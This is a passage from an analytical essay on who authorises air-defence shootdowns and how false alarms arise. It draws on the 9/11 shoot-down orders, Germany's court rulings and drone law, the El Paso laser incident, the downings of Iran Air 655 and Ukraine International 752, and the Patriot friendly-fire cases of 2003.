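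Donovan Phillips, a philosopher, approaches the same point through just war theory, which holds that only a legitimate political authority may take a society into war. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) rejects a common argument that autonomous weapons would make wars disproportionately harmful, but doubts that a machine able to open hostilities without human involvement can meet the requirement of proper authority. He writes mainly about conflict with armed groups rather than missile defence. His doubt applies most directly to a peacetime shot at another state's rocket, because the shot itself could start the war. It applies less strongly once an attack is plainly under way and leaders have ordered the country's defence.

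Guetlein's plan reflects this difference, with people approving shots in peacetime and automation taking over as an attack grows. It also suits the odds of a false alarm, since nearly every alarm in a real mass attack is true. But somebody has to recognise the mass attack. The test data of 1979 showed a large Soviet attack, rather than a single doubtful track that a careful crew might have questioned. This is the situation in which operators would turn Golden Dome towards full automation. The same false picture could then lead them to change the setting and also supply the system with targets.

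One safeguard would be to require evidence from outside the system's own displays, such as a direct call to a radar station, before anyone changes the setting, and to name the person who must hear it. This check would take time only once, at the start, rather than for each missile. It would take too long to stop a surprise attack in its boost phase, so a government that adopted it would be choosing to intercept the first missiles in midcourse, when there are minutes to check whether they are real.

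## Who may order an aircraft shot down in peacetime

A hijacked airliner is much slower than a missile and may fly for half an hour before it reaches its target, which can give a civilian leader time to decide whether to shoot down that particular aircraft. American leaders tried to make such a decision on 11 September 2001, and investigators later reconstructed, almost minute by minute, what happened to the shoot-down order.

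### The order of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four airliners. They crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, at 9:37, and turned the fourth, United 93, towards Washington. An American order to use force normally goes from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to a military commander, here the head of NORAD. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that this chain barely functioned that day. President Bush had left Florida on Air Force One at about 9:54, and his line to the White House kept cutting out. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, had gone to the Pentagon car park to help with the rescue. Vice President Dick Cheney gave the shoot-down order instead, from a shelter at the White House.

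Cheney reached the shelter's conference room at about 9:58. He and Bush both remembered a phone call soon afterwards in which Bush agreed that pilots could shoot down hijacked aircraft that refused to divert. The Commission found no documentary evidence of this call, and two people taking notes near Cheney did not record it. Bush's earliest documented confirmation came in a call at 10:18, after Cheney had probably given the order twice.

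| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The Secret Service tells the shelter that an aircraft is heading for Washington |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania as passengers fight the hijackers |
| 10:10 | Fighter pilots over Washington hear that they have "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10–10:15 | An aide reports the aircraft 80 miles away, and Cheney authorises fighters to engage it |
| 10:12–10:18 | The aide reports it 60 miles away, and Cheney says yes again |
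| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer relays the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre |
| 10:18–10:20 | Cheney phones Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | NORAD's commander for the continental United States has the order sent out by instant message |

Cheney decided within seconds, which his chief of staff compared to the time a batter takes to decide to swing. The order then took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the Northeast Air Defense Sector, the NORAD unit in New York state that controlled the fighters. The 9/11 Commission could not establish how the order moved through NORAD. Logs quoted in the Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, a declassified staff paper, show that NORAD's western sector asked at 10:11 which rules applied. The continental headquarters answered at 10:16, and again at 10:26, that peacetime rules were still in force.

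The commander of the north-eastern sector did not pass the order on because he did not understand its ramifications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The order had arrived as a chat message about a situation for which nobody had trained, whereas a nuclear launch order reaches its crews in a fixed format that they have rehearsed. The pilots' only instruction was to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and, as he understood it, had already shot down a couple of aircraft, but both claims were false.

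The conditions for firing also changed as the order was relayed. The White House officer told the Pentagon that fighters could engage an inbound aircraft if they could verify that it had been hijacked. The 10:31 message allowed them to shoot down "tracks of interest" that did not respond. Under this second wording, unlike the first, fighters could shoot down an airliner that only had a broken radio.

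A third version reached a different group of pilots. General David Wherley, who commanded an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, had heard that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air. A Secret Service agent relayed instructions to him by phone from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. The pilots were to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. Wherley translated this as "weapons free", which left the decision to fire to the lead pilot. Fighters with these orders began taking off at 10:42. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about these fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew either. For a time, some fighters over Washington could fire at their pilots' discretion while others had no permission to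 fire.

None of this affected United 93. The Commission estimated that it would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not intervened, 8 to 18 minutes before the sector learned that it could shoot. The Commission doubted NORAD officials' claim that they would have stopped the aircraft anyway, because the military did not learn of the hijacking until after the crash. The staff paper suggests that NORAD's standing rules let its commander declare an aircraft hostile without asking the president. But those rules assumed an attack from abroad, and the Commission thought it unlikely that a NORAD officer would have used them against an American airliner.

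The delay looks less harmful because every aircraft that Cheney is known to have ordered shot down from the shelter was either harmless or no longer in the air. The aircraft reported 80 and then 60 miles away was United 93, which had already crashed. The Secret Service was getting its reports from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which may have been watching a display of the flight's projected path rather than its radar echo. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard of another hijacked aircraft, only 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to engage, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter.

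A fighter pilot who got close enough would probably have recognised a helicopter, so the break in the chain of command may not be what saved it. Still, the people giving the order had no good way to check what they were hearing. The FAA, whose controllers track civil flights, did not join the military's main conference call until 10:17. Its representative on the call had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's senior officials.

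### Two generals with authority to fire

Within days, Bush approved new rules, which General Ralph Eberhart, the head of NORAD, described to the New York Times. According to the newspaper's report, *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets* (2001), there had previously been no formal rules for an airliner hijacked over the United States by suicide attackers. Two regional commanders could now order a shoot-down without asking anyone. They were Major General Larry Arnold, who had sent the 10:31 message and was responsible for the continental United States, and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz, in Alaska. They could use this power only as a last resort, when an attack was seconds away. "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the president," Eberhart said.

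Rumsfeld explained the reasoning at a briefing on 27 September, which CNN's *America's New War* (2001) transcribed. He said soldiers usually have wide freedom to fire because their own lives may be in danger. With a hijacked airliner, the passengers are at risk, so the military does not need the same freedom and authority can stay at "very senior levels". Rumsfeld added that he, the president and the senior commanders were never more than a minute or two from a secure phone.

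This arrangement addresses the delay of 11 September by shortening the chain of command when time runs out, but it does not by itself give the general better information than Cheney had. Other changes did more to improve that information. NORAD opened a direct telephone line to the FAA, which placed a liaison officer in NORAD's operations centre, and NORAD's staff could call up details of any civil flight on their screens. The number of fighters on ten-minute alert rose from 14 at seven bases to more than 100 at 26. A fighter pilot who arrives early can look at the aircraft, try to raise it by radio, use hand signals or fly across its path, any of which may show that the crew is merely lost.

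In the two weeks after the attacks, NORAD treated any airliner with a failed radio or silent transponder as suspect, and several times sent up fighters in response to false alarms. None of the fighters fired. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at the same briefing that he worried more about pilots hesitating too long than about their firing too readily. Nobody has repeated the attack in the United States since, so there is no evidence of how a general would use the delegated power against a real hijacking.

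In February 2023, the decision did reach the president. Days after a fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, President Biden approved shooting down three unidentified objects over Alaska, Yukon and Lake Huron. He later said they had most likely been balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Everyone in the chain of command had done their job, and nobody on the ground was hurt, but the president knew no more than the pilots about what the objects were.

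### Germany's ban on shooting down innocent passengers

In January 2003, an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed when the authorities let him make a phone call. The German parliament responded with the Aviation Security Act of 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for the minister, could give the order.

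Section 14(3) lasted about a year before the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void. Six people who often flew had complained that it allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime. The court relied mainly on human dignity, which the first article of the German constitution protects absolutely, so the state may never treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft are already helpless, and a government that kills them to save people on the ground uses their deaths as a means to that end.

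The court rejected each of the government side's counterarguments. One was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. It called the idea that people accept this risk when they board a plane an entirely preposterous fiction. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only means that the constitution allows.

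The judges also considered how much a minister could know. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told them that a fighter pilot can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft and sees little of what is happening on board, so the hijackers' intentions would usually remain a guess until the end. It warned that a minister might give the order too early. A cabin crew union added that messages have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation on board can change in seconds. This happened on United 93, where the passengers had ended the threat to Washington before Cheney gave his first order. Under the dignity argument, however, even a minister with perfect information would not be allowed to fire.

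The court said that it did not need to decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be committing a crime. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said publicly that he would give such an order in an emergency, whether or not the law allowed it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar shoot-down power in 2008.

A second dispute was over who decides. The German constitution lets the armed forces help in a disaster or grave accident, and treats an imminent attack by aircraft as such an accident. If the danger is confined to one federal state (*Land*), it can ask for help, and the 2005 act left the decision to the defence minister. If the danger affects several states, the constitution gives the decision to the federal government, but the act allowed the defence minister to decide, after consulting the interior minister, when the cabinet could not act in time.

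In its plenary order, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) rejected that exception. The federal government means the chancellor and all the ministers deciding together. Neither they nor parliament can delegate the decision to a single member of the government, however urgent the case. The same order relaxed another part of the 2006 judgment by allowing military weapons in such cases as a last resort. One judge, Reinhard Gaier, dissented on this point, complaining that the court was giving the government what it had failed to obtain by amending the constitution. The following year, in a ruling summarised in *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the court struck out the defence minister's emergency power. It upheld the milder measures, so fighters may still force an aircraft to turn or land, threaten to shoot, and fire warning shots.

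The cabinet rule is hard to reconcile with the speed of an aircraft. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers the roughly 250 kilometres from Hamburg to Berlin in about 17 minutes, crossing several states on the way. The judges had observed in 2006 that there would generally not be enough time to act in the way the constitution requires, but they did not regard this as a reason to change the requirement.

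Fighters may check, divert or warn a stray aircraft without any cabinet decision, because this counts as technical help to air traffic control. Once the authorities determine that someone intends to use the aircraft as a weapon, the same actions count as a threat of force and need a formal decision. The pilots therefore have more freedom while the aircraft is merely suspicious than when they know it is dangerous. This order makes sense for false alarms, since the early steps can reveal a harmless cause such as a broken radio, but it delays the response to a real attack when speed matters most.

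### Drones and the German law of 2026

The court found in 2006 that the dignity argument does not apply to shooting down a drone, because a drone carries no passengers. The German government used that distinction in its bill, the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), which cites a marked rise in drone sightings over power stations and other critical sites since Russia invaded Ukraine. In a covering letter, Chancellor Friedrich Merz wrote that drones appeared in German airspace almost daily, some of them presumably flown for foreign states, and that the police did not yet have the equipment to stop them all.

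The law adds a section 15a, which lets the armed forces use weapons against drones to prevent a particularly grave accident. Previously, they could only divert drones, threaten force or fire warning shots. The law also changes who makes the decision if the danger is confined to one state. The defence minister used to decide personally, in consultation with the interior ministry. Now the defence ministry decides and, according to the bill, can delegate the decision internally. It only has to inform the interior ministry without delay.

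The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that the governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it, along with the far-right AfD. The upper house cleared it on 6 March, according to Stemmler's *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* (2026).

| Case | Who decides | If time is short |
|---|---|---|
| United States, hijacked airliner (rules of September 2001) | The president | A regional general |
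| Germany, hijacked airliner under the 2005 act | The defence minister | The minister's deputy in cabinet |
| Germany, airliner with innocent passengers, since 2006 | No law permits a shoot-down | No exception |
| Germany, drone threatening one state, since 2026 | The defence ministry, at the state's request | An official with delegated power |
| Germany, drone threatening several states | The whole federal government | No exception |

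The new power is limited. Under the court's 2012 order, catastrophic harm must be imminent, and soldiers may use military weapons only as a last resort. The power would probably not cover a drone that photographs a power station, although flights like that prompted the law. The whole cabinet must still decide what to do about a drone that endangers more than one state.

The Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) records sharp disagreement about who is responsible for drone defence. The conservatives thought the law made this clear. The Greens thought it left responsibility partly with the army and partly with the states, so that each could blame the other if something went wrong. The Left party argued that section 15a went beyond what the constitution allows, and that shooting down a drone carrying chemical or radioactive material would not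 remove the danger. The Greens repeated in an August motion that the new rules had not settled who was responsible (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2026).

The Greens' objection about who authorises a shot has some merit. A journalist or a court could name the person who had decided under the old rule, but that person may now be a duty officer. The minister still answers to parliament for the ministry, but may not have known about the drone. It is harder to judge how much protection against false positives the law removes. Consulting the interior ministry took time and would have caught a mistake only if that ministry knew something the army did not. It sometimes might, because it oversees the federal police, who watch for drones at airports.

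Warnings also protect harmless drones less reliably than harmless airliners. The 2006 judgment accepted some uncertainty about aircraft carrying only suspected attackers, because a harmless pilot could respond to a warning by turning away or landing. A drone may be unable to do this because its operator may be kilometres away and unaware that anyone is about to shoot. Some objects that look like drones have no operator.

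### The laser at El Paso

On 9 February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired a high-energy laser at an object near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso International Airport in Texas. The Pentagon had let the agency use the laser, and the agency believed it was firing at a Mexican drug cartel's drone. A US official told NPR (2026) that the object appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. One source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also called it a balloon.

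Late the following evening the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso for what was meant to be ten days, but reopened it within hours. In Semafor's *Confusion surrounds sudden El Paso airspace closure* (2026), an administration official said that cartel drones had crossed the border and that the Pentagon had disabled them. Nobody outside the government has corroborated this. Drones often cross that part of the border, so the claim could be true, but most of the reporting points to a dispute between agencies about the laser.

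Reports differ on whether anyone consulted the FAA. A source in a report carried by Military Times (2026) said that the laser was deployed without coordination with the FAA. According to Flying Magazine's *Anti-Drone Laser Test Prompted El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026), CBS News heard that the border agency had notified the FAA. These accounts can both be true if the agency announced its plans and did not wait for an answer. Sources quoted by DW said that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the risk to air traffic on 20 February, and that the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval.

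The FAA had also objected beforehand. The Wikipedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*, citing press reports, says a senior FAA lawyer repeatedly warned the Pentagon and the border agency that the airspace would close unless the uncoordinated laser tests stopped. After the balloon incident, the Pentagon replied that the tests would continue. ASIS, an association of security professionals, noted that a ten-day closure would have ended the day after the planned meeting, which suggests that the FAA wanted to keep aircraft away until it had assessed the laser.

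An FAA veto might not have saved the balloon, because a balloon carries no transponder and air traffic controllers would have known little about a small object drifting near the border. But the FAA could judge the danger to other air traffic, such as an airliner behind the target or a pilot dazzled by the beam. On 11 September the military had struggled to reach the FAA by telephone. At El Paso the agencies were in contact for days, but the FAA had no power to stop the laser and could only halt flights.

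## Airliners shot down by mistake: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

The mistaken orders of 11 September 2001 and the laser shot at El Paso killed nobody, but two other false positives killed 466 people. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air 655 for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf with 290 people aboard. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew mistook Ukraine International 752 for a cruise missile and shot it down soon after it left Tehran with 176 people aboard. In both cases a superior could have refused the shot. The captain of the Vincennes asked the admiral above him for permission, and the admiral agreed based on a false report. According to the Iranian government, its operator needed approval, got no reply and fired anyway.

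### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. One of its ships, the Vincennes, carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers could track many aircraft at once. On the morning of 3 July the ship was firing at Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (US Department of Defense, 1988), compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's path and the buttons the operators pressed. The heights below come from the ship's data.

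| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Height (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft, and the crew labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 6:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The Vincennes sends its first radio warning |
| 6:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code, and the crew concludes that the aircraft is an F-14 |
| 6:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The admiral agrees that the ship may fire, after a warning |
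| 6:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 6:53 | 15 | 11,000 | Crew members start to report a descent |
| 6:54:05 | under 12 | over 12,000 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 6:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

American ships in the Gulf had a standing order to label every track that began in Iran "assumed enemy", so the label needed no further evidence. Recent events made it easy to believe. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, Iran had just moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around 4 July. In the previous month, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. More than 1,000 airliners crossed the Gulf every week, but a crew used to challenging mostly military aircraft could easily forget how many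 harmless ones it never had reason to challenge.

The F-14 report began with a misread IFF reply. Military and civil aircraft both use transponder mode III, while only military aircraft use mode II. The Airbus replied only in mode III, with the code that the airport tower had assigned. But an operator on the Vincennes, using a separate IFF console, saw a mode II reply with a code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The console did not follow moving aircraft automatically, so he had to point it himself. He had pointed it at Bandar Abbas as the Airbus took off, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. Layers of air near the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so the mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

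The ship's main computer never linked that code to the airliner, but the crew did, by word of mouth. An operator then typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screens in front of the captain. One officer jumped up and called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

In the last half minute before Rogers decided, a petty officer who passed air information to his superiors began to report that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, as it had been since take-off. Fogarty could not fully explain the error. The petty officer may have read out the distance, which was falling, and his listeners taken it for the height, or he may have confused the two numbers on his display. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously made the data fit. Several crew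 members later remembered a height of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a reading half a minute after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling.

Anyone at a console could have selected the aircraft and read its altitude on a small display, though the large screens did not show it. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had one of these displays directly in front of him, but he passed on the report that the airliner was descending without checking it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a glance at the display would have shown him that the airliner was climbing.

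The warnings did not help either. The American ships sent five on a military distress frequency, although the Navy had briefed ships arriving in the Gulf that airliners would not answer there. They sent four more on the civilian distress frequency. Most of these gave a course, a speed and a position, which Fogarty found did not make clear which pilot the ship was calling. Only the last, from the frigate USS Sides, included a transponder code, which a pilot could have compared with his own. Fogarty thought the Iranian crew were probably too busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers to listen, but Rogers had counted their silence as a sign of hostility.

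A warning that reached an airliner could also be dangerous. Less than a month before Iran Air 655 was shot down, a British Airways flight obeyed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

### The admiral's approval

The rules of engagement let Rogers, as captain, declare an aircraft hostile and fire if he had to act before he could consult his superiors. At 6:51 the Vincennes's crew nevertheless told the admiral commanding American forces in the Gulf, aboard the flagship USS Coronado, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. Rogers intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The admiral agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first.

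According to the US Department of Defense, the admiral considered that the Vincennes had identified an F-14, that the aircraft was heading for the ship, and that he had ordered a warning. The identification was false, but he had no way to find out. The flagship's data link, which should have shown him other ships' tracks, was not working, so he depended on the radio. He would have heard the same words whether the aircraft was an F-14 or an airliner that the crew mistook for one. With no working screen, he was worse off than a checker who shares the first operator's screen.

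The false information soon reached Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer. He too was repeating what the ship had reported when he initially told the public that the aircraft had been flying at over 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

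The Sides, 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft and had its height roughly right. Two of the ship's crew thought it was a regular Iranian airline flight and remembered telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides had not recognised it as an airliner, but he judged it no threat because of its distance from his ship on its expected course, what he knew of an F-14's ability to attack ships, and the absence of any detected fighter radar signals. A call asking the Sides for the aircraft's height and transponder code could have cast doubt on the F-14 report in a few seconds. About three minutes passed between the admiral's approval and the launch, and Fogarty's timeline contains no such call.

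Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. The delay gave him more than a minute, and the only important information he received in that time was the false report that the aircraft was descending.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the reported descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought neither mistake was decisive. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" closing on the ship, and that an attacker could have used a civilian code or none. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. Crowe was right that the IFF code proved little either way. But Rogers had already held fire once for lack of evidence, which suggests that a correct report of a steady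 climb might have made him wait again.

The radar and computer therefore worked, but the people relaying their data made mistakes, and the equipment made those mistakes easy. The simplest safeguard would have been for the air-warfare officer to read the height from his own console before the captain turned the key. Crowe similarly recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report that arrives just before firing. He also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

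Fogarty also proposed changing the training, though he considered the crew adequately trained. In an exercise off the Philippines in May, the crew had distinguished 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, but mainly by a secure military IFF code that airliners do not carry. He suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes. This would be a form of red-team testing that included the crew.

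Nobody was punished for shooting down Iran Air 655. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not checking the information he passed to the captain.

### The misaligned launcher near Tehran

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counter-attack, the Revolutionary Guards positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran and put them on the highest alert, but the city's international airport stayed open. The Guards' aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, later said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire".

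Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, responded in June with *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), written by a team of officials with access to classified intelligence. The two reports broadly agree on the last three minutes but disagree about much of what led up to them.

The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. It shows a target's direction correctly only if its north reference is right. According to Iran, the crew moved it 100 metres at 4:54 and left its direction reading wrong by 105 degrees. An earlier Iranian report had put the error at 107 degrees (Binnie, 2020). With 105 degrees added to its bearing and heading, an aircraft south-east of the launcher (bearing 135) and flying north-west (heading 315)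 would appear on the screen to the south-west (240), flying north-east (60), so an airliner leaving Tehran's airport would look like something arriving from Iraq.

The misalignment should not have affected the launcher's measurements of height or speed. Missile experts told the Canadian team that a climbing airliner would still have appeared to climb, although the team did not know how precisely this launcher measured height. As on the Vincennes, the operator may have been able to see that the aircraft was climbing, which was the most useful clue. IFF may not have helped, because Russian military equipment often sends its queries on a different radio band from the one airliners answer. The Canadian team could not establish whether this launcher had IFF at all.

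The operator detected Flight 752 at 6:13:56, about two minutes after it took off. He classified it as a threat, and at 6:14:19 he tried to report it to a coordination centre, which had to approve any launch. The message did not get through, and the centre's recordings contain no trace of it. He fired at 6:14:39. The missile exploded near the aircraft, and he launched another at 6:15:09. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports Iran's finding that the second missile probably did not affect the aircraft. The Canadian team thought this missile exploded but could not tell how much damage it caused.

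Hajizadeh said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by Iran's own timeline, 43 seconds passed between detection and the first launch, and another 30 before the second. The operator could probably also have aborted a shot in flight, because the Tor steers its missiles by radio, and experts told the Canadian team that cutting off the guidance would likely prevent a hit.

### Approval that never came

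Under the rule that Iran describes, an operator who heard nothing from the coordination centre did not have permission to fire, but this operator acted as though the decision was his. American doctrine would let a unit cut off from its headquarters make that decision, but Iran says it never delegated the power to fire to individual operators. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict this, though it thought Iran had probably delegated approval to a lower level of command than usual.

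The launcher evidently did not enforce the rule. A lock that opened only with a code from the coordination centre, like those on American nuclear weapons, would have stopped both missiles. But it would also have left the crew unable to shoot at a real cruise missile whenever communications failed, which would give an enemy a strong reason to disrupt them.

The lock's value would also depend on what the person approving the shot knows. The American admiral who answered the ship's call about Flight 655 knew only what the ship told him. In the case of Flight 752, the Iranian military had taken over the clearance of departures at about 4:00, so that its air defences could tell civilian flights from attackers, and it had cleared the airliner to start its engines at 5:55. According to Iran, a joint civil and military centre was also receiving the airport's radar data. The coordination centre never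 answered the call, but if it had this information, answering could have saved the airliner. The Canadian team could not establish whether the information had reached the centre.

A backup line would have helped in Tehran, provided the centre had the flight information and the operator waited for a reply. The radio on the Vincennes worked well enough, so a faster or more reliable voice link would have passed on the same mistaken information.

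### Where the Canadian and Iranian accounts part

| Question | Iran's final report | Government of Canada |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the misalignment? | An error when the crew moved the launcher at 4:54 | Possible, but so short a move would not normally require realignment |
| What was the launcher doing before 6:07? | Standing by | Probably operating, given the high alert |
| Did the operator try to call? | Yes, but the message did not get through | Unconfirmed; if the link failed, overload was likelier than jamming |
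| Whose errors mattered? | The operator's | Also those of his commanders and of the officials who kept the airspace open |

The most important of these disputes is about how long the launcher was on standby. Four airliners left the airport between 5:00 and 5:39, after the launcher had moved, and FlightGlobal called the launcher crew's singling out of Flight 752 a hazy aspect of the case. Iran says the launcher became operational only five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If its radar was off until then, Flight 752 was the first departure the operator saw, and nobody had much chance to notice that the directions were wrong.

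The Government of Canada finds this hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert. If the radar was on, the four earlier airliners would also have seemed to come from Iraq. The operator should have asked his command about each of them, and the command should have noticed that he was reporting known flights in the wrong place. The Canadian team concludes that the commanders very likely missed several chances to correct the error or remove the operator.

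This is an inference, and some of the intelligence behind it is secret. It also doesn't explain why an operator who had been seeing false attackers since five o'clock fired only at the fifth. Perhaps his command had identified the others while communications still worked, but that would make its failure to notice the misalignment even harder to explain. Iran could settle much of this by releasing the launcher's recordings, but it had not done so when the Canadian team reported.

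The other large disagreement is about how far back to trace the causes. Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet* quotes Iran's aviation authority as saying that the aircraft would not have become a target if any link in a chain of errors had been missing. Iran's final report starts that chain at the launcher and leaves the armed forces to investigate the military's wider conduct. The Canadian team starts it earlier, with the decision to place launchers on high alert beside a working airport. Iran had rated the risk of misidentification as "low" for flights from Tehran, and as high or very high only near the Iraqi border.

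Canada's argument is stronger, because closing Tehran's airspace would have protected Flight 752 even with the launcher misaligned, the link broken and the operator ready to disobey. At 3:40 that morning the US aviation regulator had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace, citing the danger of misidentification, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list. Iran issued no warning for the Tehran area.

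### The court cases over Flight 752

An Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces in April 2023 and gave the launcher's commander the heaviest sentence. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine did not accept that Iran had investigated or prosecuted the case properly. In July 2023 they sued Iran at the International Court of Justice under the Montreal Convention of 1971, which obliges states to prevent and punish the intentional destruction of civil aircraft. An important question is therefore whether the convention covers an operator who fired deliberately but mistook the target.

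In January 2024 the four countries opened a second case, before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. Iran objected that the council had no power to hear the complaint. The council rejected that objection in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the following month. At that point neither body had ruled on whether Iran was legally responsible. Iran had itself sued the United States in the same court in 1989, over Flight 655. The two countries settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

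### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones. After the aircraft was damaged, the crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, published in February 2025, found that objects from outside had pierced the aircraft, but did not identify the weapon or who had fired it. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He blamed the presence of a Ukrainian drone and technical faults in the Russian system.

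Neither the preliminary report nor Putin's statement explains whether a person or a computer selected the target, or whether the crew had permission to fire. Without that information, nobody outside the Russian military can tell whether the machine, the human decision or the communications link failed. Closing the airspace around Grozny before the airliner arrived would have protected it whichever of these failed.

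## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

Russia has said little about how its missiles damaged the Azerbaijani airliner. British and American investigators have published far more about three friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot system at the start of the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. The next day an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

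Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US defense secretary independent advice. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. It was not there to shoot at aircraft. Both shootings began when the computer reported a missile that did not exist.

### The Tornado

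The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 in the morning, and it had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement let it fire in self-defence on its own authority.

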